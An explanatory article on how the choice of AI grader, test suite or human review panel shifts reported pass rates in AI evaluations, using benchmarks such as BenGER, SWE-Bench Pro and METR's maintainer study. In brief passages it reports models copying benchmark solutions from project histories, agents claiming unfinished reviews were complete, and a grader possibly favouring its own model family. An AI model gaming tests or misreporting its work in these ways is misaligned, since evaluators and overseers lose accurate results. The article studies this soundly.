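# How the choice of grader or review panel affects AI evaluation pass rates

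## Graders, panels and pass rates

In an AI evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of tasks and a grader judges each result. Developers and researchers usually report a pass rate, which is the share of outputs the grader accepted. The grader may be a program, another AI model, a person, or a panel, which combines the verdicts of two or more graders on the same output. Leaderboards compare AI models by pass rate, and AI companies consult pass rates when they decide whether a new model is safe to release.

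Different graders can give the same AI outputs different pass rates. Human graders also disagree about identical work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes how Starch and Elliott found in 1912 and 1913 that teachers' marks for the same exams differed by dozens of points.

### From an answer to a pass rate

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve AI systems on exam cases in German law. Each system reads a set of facts and writes a full case solution in the form German law students learn: name the legal rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts, and conclude. An AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then receives the case, an expert's model solution and the system's answer, but not the identity of the answer's author.

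The grader scores each answer against a rubric of ten criteria worth 100 points in total. A correct result earns up to 20 points, legal knowledge and the application of the law to the facts earn up to 15 each, and careful citation earns at most 2. An answer needs 50 points to pass, which corresponds to the lowest passing grade in German state examinations. Answers with 50 and 95 points count equally as passes. GPT-5.4 passed all fifteen cases that the team wrote for the benchmark, and Llama-4 passed three (20%).

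Nagl and colleagues also had five other AI models grade the same answers, with the same rubric, instructions and cut-off. The pass rate across all twelve systems ranged from 58% to 88%.

| AI grader | Pass rate on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Opus-4.7 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88% |

### Kinds of grader

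The simplest grading method is answer matching, in which a program compares the output with an answer key. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on Japanese financial certification exams, uses it for multiple-choice questions. A pattern search extracts the option the system chose, and an AI grader is used only if the output is malformed. Answer matching suits questions whose right answer can take very few forms. Question writers can make matching easier by specifying the format, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) do in *Humanity's First Exam* when they ask for a list of colors in order, separated by semicolons.

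A test suite grades software by running it. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a coding benchmark in which a system's change to a program passes if the tests that failed on the original code now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks, each with a hand-written program that checks how the software behaves, regardless of how the system built it. The research group Epoch AI reports the DeepSWE pass rate as the share of scored attempts that pass over four runs of the full set.

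Test suites give the same verdict every time, but the verdict can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, so they failed working software. Others checked too little and passed incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two.

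An AI grader, like the one in *BenGER*, can judge a long free-text answer and accept wordings that are missing from the answer key. But its verdicts vary from run to run, and someone has to check them against human judgments, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Human raters are slower and cost more. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and accepted each one or sent it back.

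Panels can consist of people, AI models or both. *LabOPBench* (2026), which tests decisions in laboratory work, has GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately score every response from 0 to 3 and reports the average. Microsoft's *Grader*, the manual page for a panel tool, gives an example in which three AI graders score one output 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80. The tool averages these to 0.73 and compares the result with a cut-off, which is 0.5 by default. It can instead use the median, the lowest score or a majority vote, and the choice can decide the outcome. With a cut-off of 0.7, the same output would pass on the average but fail on the lowest score.

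### Measuring a grader's errors

Identifying a grader's errors requires a reference judgment to compare its verdicts with, usually from human experts. In a hypothetical example, experts examine 100 outputs and find 60 good and 40 bad, and a grader then judges the same 100.

| | Experts: good | Experts: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Grader fails | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

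Sensitivity is the share of good outputs the grader passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The grader passed 62% of the outputs, close to the experts' 60%, although it misjudged 14 of them. The six good outputs it failed nearly cancel the eight bad ones it passed.

The errors may not cancel out. A grader that made all 14 of its mistakes by failing good outputs would report a 46% pass rate, and one that made all 14 by passing bad outputs would report 74%. All three graders are 86% accurate, but the one that reports 46% is the strictest, meaning it passes the fewest of the same outputs, and the one that reports 74% is the most lenient.

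AI graders can differ in the kind of mistake they make. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions with known solutions. Varying the instructions and the amount of reasoning gave them 60 graders, whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. On 124 answers where nearly all of the graders agreed, GPT-5.5's mistakes were all false fails and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false passes. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 answers the reference judgment was the verdict that at least 90% of these same graders had reached. A mistake that nearly all of them shared would therefore have counted as correct.

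Human reference judgments also vary. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams. The highest and lowest marks for each exam differed by 6.5 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. A grader's measured sensitivity and specificity would therefore differ somewhat if other experts supplied the reference judgments. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict, which is easier for software bugs than for legal opinions.

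### Why two graders report different rates

One reason is that a grader's judgments vary randomly, so it may judge the same output differently the second time. When GPT-5.4-mini regraded the *BenGER* answers three times, its scores for a single answer typically varied by about 3.5 points out of 100. People do this too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* describes a study in which 28 programming graders shared a rubric but agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance, and were inconsistent even when they regraded work they had already graded.

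Over many outputs, much of this noise cancels, since some answers gain from luck and others lose. It cancels less well when most outputs sit on one side of the cut-off. METR asked its maintainers to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted years before, without saying where they came from. The maintainers accepted 68%. Inconsistency could only pull that rate down, because every change in the set had passed once. (Standards may also have risen in the meantime, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, so noise may not account for the whole gap.)

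Another reason is that one grader can be consistently stricter than another, even when both look for the same qualities. High agreement can hide this difference. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people checked a random sample of 100 automated verdicts. The first agreed with the automated grader on 92.9% of the clear cases, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. But in six of the seven disagreements the human verdict was stricter, which is enough to lower the pass rate by about five percentage points. Human graders also differ from one another in strictness. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labeled the same 168 images, and their average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

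Differences in how strictly the models grade account for most of the spread in the *BenGER* table. Three people graded a sample of the answers without knowing who wrote them. On the AI-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini's scores averaged within a point of the human graders', while Qwen3.5-397B's were about 17 points higher and Gemini-3.1-Pro's about 18. Rerunning GPT-5.4-mini moved its average by only three or four points.

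A grader can be stricter with some answers than with others, though, so a single number does not describe its strictness. On human-written answers, the same Gemini model was only about 7 points above the human graders. It was at least as generous as Qwen3.5-397B to the AI-written sample, yet it passed far fewer answers overall, 74% against 88%. This is probably because Gemini-3.1-Pro gave the strongest systems very high marks but gave Llama-4, the weakest, an average of 38, compared with 52 from Qwen3.5-397B. Extra points raise the pass rate only when they lift an answer over the cut-off. Instructions also affect strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer, more detailed prompts made nine of their ten models stricter.

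Finally, graders may differ in what they count as good. SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, checks whether a change to a program works. METR's maintainers also asked whether they would want the code in their project, and they rejected many changes that had passed the tests, some for poor style and some because the code did not solve the problem. *BenGER* has a smaller example in its set of 531 short yes-or-no legal questions. When answers only have to match the key, Gemini-3.1-Pro scores 83% and Qwen3-235B 73%. When they are graded instead by a rubric that also covers the reasoning, the two systems score 87% and 69%, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 18.

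These reasons call for different responses. Repeated grading averages out random inconsistency, but it doesn't correct for a strict grader. An evaluator who has measured a difference in strictness can try to adjust for it. When graders disagree about what good work is, no adjustment can settle the disagreement, and the evaluator has to decide what the pass rate should measure.

It can be hard to tell from the numbers alone why two reviews disagree. In OpenAI's audit, AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken, while software engineers found 249. The engineers may have applied the same definition more strictly. They may also have defined a broken task more broadly, since they named tests that check too little as the main fault more than twice as often as the other review did.

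### Where the grader matters

If one grader scores every system, its strictness affects them all and the ranking stays mostly the same. The five additional graders in *BenGER* ranked the twelve systems in almost the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is an identical order), although two of them moved GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus-4.7 into first place.

Comparisons between systems are unreliable when different graders score them. All six graders gave Opus-4.7 a higher average than Sonnet-4.6. But someone who compared Opus-4.7's score from GPT-5.4-mini (69.3) with Sonnet-4.6's score from Gemini-3.1-Pro (75.9) would conclude that Sonnet-4.6 was clearly better. The same error can affect any row of a table that collects results from several developers, each with its own grader.

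Results can also stop being comparable over time if an evaluation replaces its grader. Nagl and colleagues used an older model, GPT-5-mini, as their main grader in an earlier version of *BenGER*. When they changed to GPT-5.4-mini, they regraded every answer to keep all the results on one scale. A change of grader may be harmless, though. On *JFinBench*, where an answer key leaves less room for judgment, a second AI grader gave scores close to the first one's.

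Often the tasks change along with the grader, which makes it impossible to tell which one changed the score. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, partly because some models had been copying solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that the replacement raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points. Better grading may explain part of the rise. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. However, Datacurve built DeepSWE and used an AI grader for the reference judgments.

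The choice of grader matters most when a pass rate is compared with a fixed threshold, because there is no second system whose score the grader also shifts. OpenAI says that evaluation results inform its decisions about releasing models, including decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If a rule took effect at a pass rate of 70%, the pass rate for the *BenGER* answers would trigger it under only three of the six graders. Whether it is worse for a grader to be too strict or too lenient depends on what the evaluation measures. A strict grader makes a model look safer than it is when passing means that the model can do something dangerous, and a lenient grader does so when passing means that the model behaved safely.

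## How a single AI grader's errors move the pass rate

The hypothetical grader above gave a 62% pass rate when 60% of the outputs were good, but it came that close only because of the mix of outputs in the example. With the same sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80%, it would give a pass rate of 27% if 10% of the outputs were good, and 83% if 90% were good. A grader's effect on the pass rate therefore depends on the quality of the system under test as well as on the grader's error rates.

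### The pass-rate formula

A grader passes some good outputs, correctly, and some bad ones, by mistake. The pass rate is the sum of the two. If the true rate is the share of outputs that are good according to the reference judgment, then:

expected pass rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In medical testing, the same relation links the share of people who test positive to the share who have the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI graders. Its example is a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones.

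| True rate | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

This grader overstates a weak system and understates a strong one. When most outputs are bad, it has many chances to pass one by mistake. When most are good, it has many chances to fail one. The two kinds of mistake cancel where true rate × (1 − sensitivity) equals (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity), which gives:

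break-even true rate = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

This grader's errors cancel out when the true pass rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. The measured pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

The errors also shrink the differences between systems. Each additional point in the true pass rate raises the expected measured pass rate by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.6 points here. If a system improves from a true 50% to a true 90%, its expected measured pass rate rises from 60% to 84%, a gain of 24 points instead of 40. The better system still has the higher expected pass rate if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and the grader's error rates are the same for both systems. If they add up to exactly 1, the expected pass rate is the same however good the system is.

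The true rate determines which kind of grader error matters more. At a true rate of 90%, losing ten points of sensitivity lowers the pass rate by nine points, while losing ten points of specificity raises it by only one. At a true rate of 10%, the sizes of these effects are reversed. Wrongly passing failures can therefore matter a lot in tests for rare, dangerous abilities. Suppose a model truly succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a dangerous task, and the grader recognizes every success but also passes 5% of the failures. The grader is right about 95% of the time, but the expected pass rate is 6.9%, more than three times the true rate.

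An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate. But the formula is exact only if the two figures describe the outputs being graded, and figures measured on one system's outputs may not hold for another's. In *BenGER*, for example, Gemini-3.1-Pro graded AI-written answers much more generously than human-written ones. A grader's specificity could also be lower for a system that makes fewer but subtler mistakes, since its bad outputs would be harder to spot.

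### Equal accuracy, different pass rates

Graders with equal accuracy can report different pass rates. Suppose half of the outputs are good. A grader that passes all of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones (sensitivity 1.0, specificity 0.8) reports a pass rate of 60%. A grader that passes 80% of the good outputs and none of the bad ones (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 1.0) reports 40%. Both are right about 90% of the outputs. In general, a grader that is wrong about 10% of outputs can report a pass rate anywhere from 10 percentage points too low to 10 points too high.

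Vaugrante and Hagendorff's October 2026 comparison of 60 graders contains many real cases of this. Each grader combined one of ten models with one of three levels of prompt detail and one of two levels of reasoning effort. The graders checked 600 answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and saw the known solution beside each one. They were 96.5% accurate on average.

The study measures the direction of a grader's errors by its leniency, the share of those errors that are false passes. Higher leniency doesn't necessarily mean that a grader passes more outputs than another, and the figure can be extreme when a grader makes few errors. For example, GPT-5.5 had 0% leniency on the 124 answers where nearly all graders agreed, but it made only five errors in 744 verdicts.

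Over all 600 answers, the largest gap in leniency between two models is 56 points, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 97% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 41%. If two graders with this gap each misgrade 3.5% of answers, the average in the study, switching from the stricter grader to the more lenient one turns 56% of the errors from false fails into false passes. False passes rise by about 2 percentage points and false fails fall by about 2, so the pass rate rises by about 4.

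These two models actually differ by more, because Gemini 3.7 Flash also made more errors. Each model gave about 3,600 verdicts in the study. The difference between a model's pass rate and the reference is its false passes minus its false fails, divided by its total verdicts.

| AI grader | False passes | False fails | Effect on pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 208 | 6 | +5.6 |
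| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 16 | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 105 | 28 | +2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 71 | 21 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 33 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 66 | 39 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 55 | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 32 | 42 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 72 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 93 | −0.8 |

Pass rates differ by up to 6.4 points depending on the grader, or by up to 3.3 points without Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may have favored answers from its own model family. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost equally accurate, with 133 and 129 errors, yet the pass rates they give differ by 2.6 points.

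Most of the reference judgments came from the graders' own consensus, so how far each grader is from the truth is uncertain. The differences between graders are more reliable, because all ten judged the same answers and changing a reference judgment would move every figure in the last column by the same amount.

### Prompts and reasoning effort

The shortest prompt in the study gave a minimal instruction, and the longest added rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. Moving from the shortest to the longest lowered the pass rate by 1.9 points on average, and by 3.9 points each for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

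Part of the reason is probably that the long prompt set a different standard. It required the grader to check the reasoning behind an answer as well as the final result, and to fail the whole answer for one critical error even if the result looked plausible. A correct result with a flawed derivation could therefore pass under the short prompt and fail under the long one. Adding detail to a prompt to make grading more careful may also change what the pass rate measures.

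The long prompt also led graders to make more errors, 475 in about 12,000 verdicts against 406 with the short prompt, but it gave a more accurate pass rate. The errors with the long prompt were nearly balanced, at 249 false passes and 226 false fails, so the average pass rate was only 0.2 points above the reference, compared with 2.1 points with the short prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, which makes sense when individual verdicts need to be right but is less clearly good advice when only the overall pass rate matters.

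Pass rates were within about 0.1 points of each other when the grader ran at low and medium reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Verdicts changed on 2% of the answers, but about as many went from fail to pass as from pass to fail. The study did not test high effort or graders that do no reasoning.

### Ambiguous outputs

Most of the disagreement in the study comes from a small group of answers. All 60 graders gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. Fewer than 90% of the graders agreed on 47 answers, and the researchers settled the reference judgment for those by hand. These 47 answers are 8% of the set and account for 79% of all errors.

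Two graders that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers but on 36.5% of the ambiguous ones. Accuracy on the ambiguous answers ranged from 34% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81% for gpt-oss 120b. Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate on these answers was 62 points higher than the reference's, and gpt-oss 120b's was 4 points higher. That 58-point difference adds only 4.6 points to the gap between the two models' overall pass rates, because few of the answers are ambiguous.

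The choice of grader would matter more in an evaluation with more borderline outputs, and many evaluations probably have more than this one, because checking an answer against a known solution leaves relatively little to judge. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four AI graders judged whether a model had taken a side in each of 300 conversations. Pairs of graders disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where the model's position was between neutral and a slight lean.

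To reduce a single grader's errors, Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest combining several graders. They tested this on two other tasks, rating how positive and how toxic sentences were, and compared the graders' ratings with those of human annotators. Averaging three graders that used different models reduced the average deviation from the human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. The reductions fell to 28% and 19% when all three graders also had the same prompt and scale. Most of the benefit came from adding the second grader.

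They did not try averaging on the pass/fail verdicts, where it may help less. Averaging removes bias when some graders are too lenient and others too strict, but seven of the ten models in the table above passed too many answers.

### Graders that miss most bad outputs

The graders in that study were usually right about both good and bad answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at the National University of Singapore, found much more lopsided accuracy. The researchers had 14 AI models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix their mistakes. Each model then classified every comment from all 14 models, including its own, as valid or invalid.

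Human experts provided the reference judgments by labeling the feedback from six of the models. They marked a comment invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3.

Most of the AI graders had a sensitivity above 96%, but their specificity was typically below 25%. They recognized nearly all the good feedback and let through at least three-quarters of the bad. Putting 96% and 25% into the formula gives:

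expected pass rate = 75% + (0.21 × true rate)

The grader would report a pass rate of 75% for a system whose feedback was always wrong, and 85.5% for a system with a true pass rate of 50%. The reported rate would be too high for any system with a true pass rate below about 95%, which is nearly every system.

The distortion is harder to notice at the true rates in this study, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A grader could pass most of the invalid comments and still judge about 91% of all comments correctly, though a grader that passed everything would do slightly better, at 92.5%. The expected pass rate over the six systems is 94.4%, less than two points above the true 92.5%. The error is larger for differences between systems. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 are 8.9 points apart according to the experts, but a grader with these error rates would put them less than 2 points apart.

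Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with the highest specificity of the 14 graders (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). The formula gives the pass rate each type of grader would produce.

| True rate | Sensitivity 96%, specificity 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.5% | 65.2% |
| 86.5% (GPT-4) | 93.2% | 78.8% |
| 95.4% (Claude Opus 3) | 95.0% | 82.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at telling the two systems apart, with a gap of 3.3 points rather than 1.9. Its pass rate would also be much closer to the true rate for a system whose true rate was 50%. But for the systems in the study, its pass rates would be 8 to 13 points too low, because almost all of the comments are good and it fails about a sixth of the good ones. Choosing the grader that caught the most bad feedback would therefore have given a worse estimate of the overall pass rate.

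The largest error in the study was also an underestimate. The 14 graders' estimates of Qwen Coder Plus's pass rate ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, and the experts' figure was 92.8%. The strictest grader was therefore 17.6 points too low, while the most generous was about 5 points too high. Jain and colleagues describe their graders as too agreeable, which is true of most of them.

Two differences may explain why these graders were so much worse at catching errors than the ones in the October 2026 study. They had no answer key for the feedback, so they had to work out what the student was trying to do, whether the comment identified the real problem, and whether the suggested fix would work. They were also older models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 among the newest. Because the task and the models both differed, comparing the two studies can't show how much each one matters. The specificity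 below 25% was measured for those models on that task, and it would be a mistake to assume it for a current grader without checking.

Unusable verdicts can also distort a pass rate. In the Singapore study, about 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, for example because the grader had not reproduced the comment it was judging in a form the program could match. If an evaluator counted every unusable verdict as a fail, a pass rate of 94% would drop to about 85%. Looser matching recovered many of these verdicts and left 3.5% missing. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had a similar problem in a pilot experiment, where the program could not read about 24% of the verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in free text. The main experiment required the graders to answer in a fixed format.

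### Rating scales and cut-offs

The choice of rating scale can change the score an AI grader gives. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six AI models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the scales differed only in their maximum. The average AI and human scores agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale.

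If scale made no difference, a model that gave an answer 3 out of 5 would also give it 6 out of 10. In a larger test with the AI models alone, this was close to true on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, but much less true for the quality of summaries and chatbot answers, especially with weaker models. On such tasks, a cut-off of 3 out of 5 and one of 6 out of 10 may pass different outputs. Some of the inconsistency may be unrelated to scale, because the models ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness in their replies. They might have changed some scores even if they had graded again on the same scale.

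Scales with negative numbers can also make a grader's ratings less accurate. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity task, the average grader's mean rating was 0.10 to 0.13 points away from the human one on three of the scales, after conversion to a range of 1 to 7. On a scale from −3 to 3 it was 0.31 points away, usually because the grader rated sentences as more toxic than humans did. The researchers suggest that models treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale, although a sentence in the middle of a toxicity scale is already partly toxic. In the most extreme case, changing only the scale moved a grader's average by 0.93 points. Detailed prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem. For sentiment, where the midpoint does mean neutral, the choice of scale hardly mattered.

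A shift in scores changes the pass rate more when more outputs are near the cut-off. The effect would be very large in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared AI graders with human raters on essays by people learning English, using ordered levels up to 5. If level 4 were the pass mark, 36.3% of the human judgments would be passes, compared with at most 4.2% for each of the three general-purpose AI models tested.

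That comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the AI graders' judgments and the human raters'. Nearly half of the human labels were averages halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. The AI graders also worked from a rewritten rubric without sample essays, so they may have missed conventions that the human raters knew. Still, the AI graders gave lower scores than the human raters, the opposite of what the Singapore study found for most of its graders. The same three models also gave lower scores on most of the other rating tasks, so AI graders are not lenient in general.

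If a grading scale has a middle option, the evaluator must also decide how to count it. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well AI graders judge agents' use of software tools, let the graders answer 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5.4 chose 0.5 for 28.2% of the records. Counting those as passes rather than fails would raise the reported pass rate by 28 percentage points without changing any of the grader's verdicts.

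How 0.5 verdicts are converted can also change which grader ranks highest. When the benchmark's team converted every 0.5 into whichever verdict matched the reference, measured agreement with the reference rose by 11.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 13.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Graders that rarely used the middle option gained less, and the new ranking of graders had almost no correlation with the old one. These gains are artificial because the conversion counts every undecided verdict as correct. The team recommends keeping all three levels.

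### Running the same grader again

An AI grader may also change its verdict when it repeats the same task. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Ayyagari had four AI graders compare answers from ten systems with a fixed reference model's answers, and ran each grader ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's flip rate was between 5% and 10% across the benchmarks. Possible causes include tiny rounding differences when a provider processes many requests together, but the experiment did not isolate the causes.

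The changes are concentrated in a minority of cases. Among the comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that it gave the same verdict all ten times on nearly nine in ten of all comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small test of two graders on 29 tasks, this time at a temperature of 1. About 14% of verdicts flipped on average, but many tasks had no flips, while others had flip rates close to 50%.

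A grader can be inconsistent on individual outputs and still give a steady pass rate. Suppose a grader judges 1,000 outputs, is consistent on 880 of them, and in effect flips a coin for the other 120. Typically, 60 of those flips will come up "pass", give or take five or six, so the pass rate changes by only about half a percentage point from run to run. This noise is larger in small evaluations. With 100 outputs and 12 coin flips, the typical variation is about 1.7 points.

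Repeated measurements support that reasoning. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review unfinished. The grader decided whether the agent's report admitted the gap, omitted it, or claimed that the review was complete. The study collected eight verdicts on each case, and all eight matched in 91.1% of cases. Most of the splits were over whether a report had claimed completeness or only failed to mention the gap. Resampling the verdicts changed the study's main rates by less than one percentage point.

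A shift of less than a point can still reorder systems that are nearly tied. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score the same outputs ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the spread between strong and weak systems, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same systems at the top every time, while the two Claude Sonnet graders changed their top three or top five in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

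The amount of variation also depends on the kind of verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna repeat 82 of its ratings, and the level was the same for 71 of them, or 87%. Luna's temperature is fixed at 1, and an ordered scale has more neighboring answers to switch between than a pass/fail choice. Many such changes would not cross a cut-off, so they would not change the pass rate.

Running an AI grader repeatedly does not remove its systematic errors, even when its verdicts are very consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI graders on choosing the better of two answers, with each pair shown in both orders. A grader that judged only the content would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from that and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away, although both scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for consistency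 between runs.

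## Automated graders compared with human raters

Comparing an AI grader with people who judge the same outputs can reveal errors that the grader makes every time, which rerunning it cannot. Researchers made this comparison in 2025 and 2026 for software, medical advice, mathematical proofs, legal essays and other professional work. The automated graders were more lenient than people in some studies, stricter in others, and both in a few.

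### Software that passes its tests

In its March 2026 study, METR compared the maintainers' verdicts with test-suite results. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software. Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

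The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI model had written a patch. It also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which favored the AI models.

In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected and used the maintainers' reviews only for patches that passed. The average pass rate was 34.9 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests. Both rates cover the same attempts, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap.

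METR's headline figure is smaller because METR adjusted it for inconsistency among the maintainers. They had accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so METR divided their acceptance rate for each AI model by 0.68. METR did not adjust the tests' pass rate, because all the human-written patches passed the tests. The adjusted gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted and adjusted gaps together imply that about 58% of the AI models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% satisfied the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment.

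The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not fix the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

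A gap of this size can grow when researchers convert pass rates into other measures. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

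### How solid the 24-point gap is

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, so their unadjusted pass rate could not have been higher than the tests'. This design partly determined the direction of the 34.9-point gap, and only its size is informative. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%).

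If maintainers would accept 3.7% of all the patches that failed, their average pass rate would rise by less than two points. But the sample was small, and METR did not draw it at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true share as high as about 19%. A share that high would add about 8 points to the maintainers' rate, or 12 after the adjustment, which would halve the adjusted gap.

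METR's standard error also doesn't account for uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers' only mistakes are rejecting good patches. If they also accepted 5% of the bad ones, the true share of acceptable AI patches would be about 28%, not 33%, and the gap would be larger than METR's estimate.

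Part of the gap reflects a different standard, since the tests do not check style. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. Counting patches that were at least 80% of the way there as passes reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about 11 points come from patches that the maintainers would have sent back but considered nearly finished.

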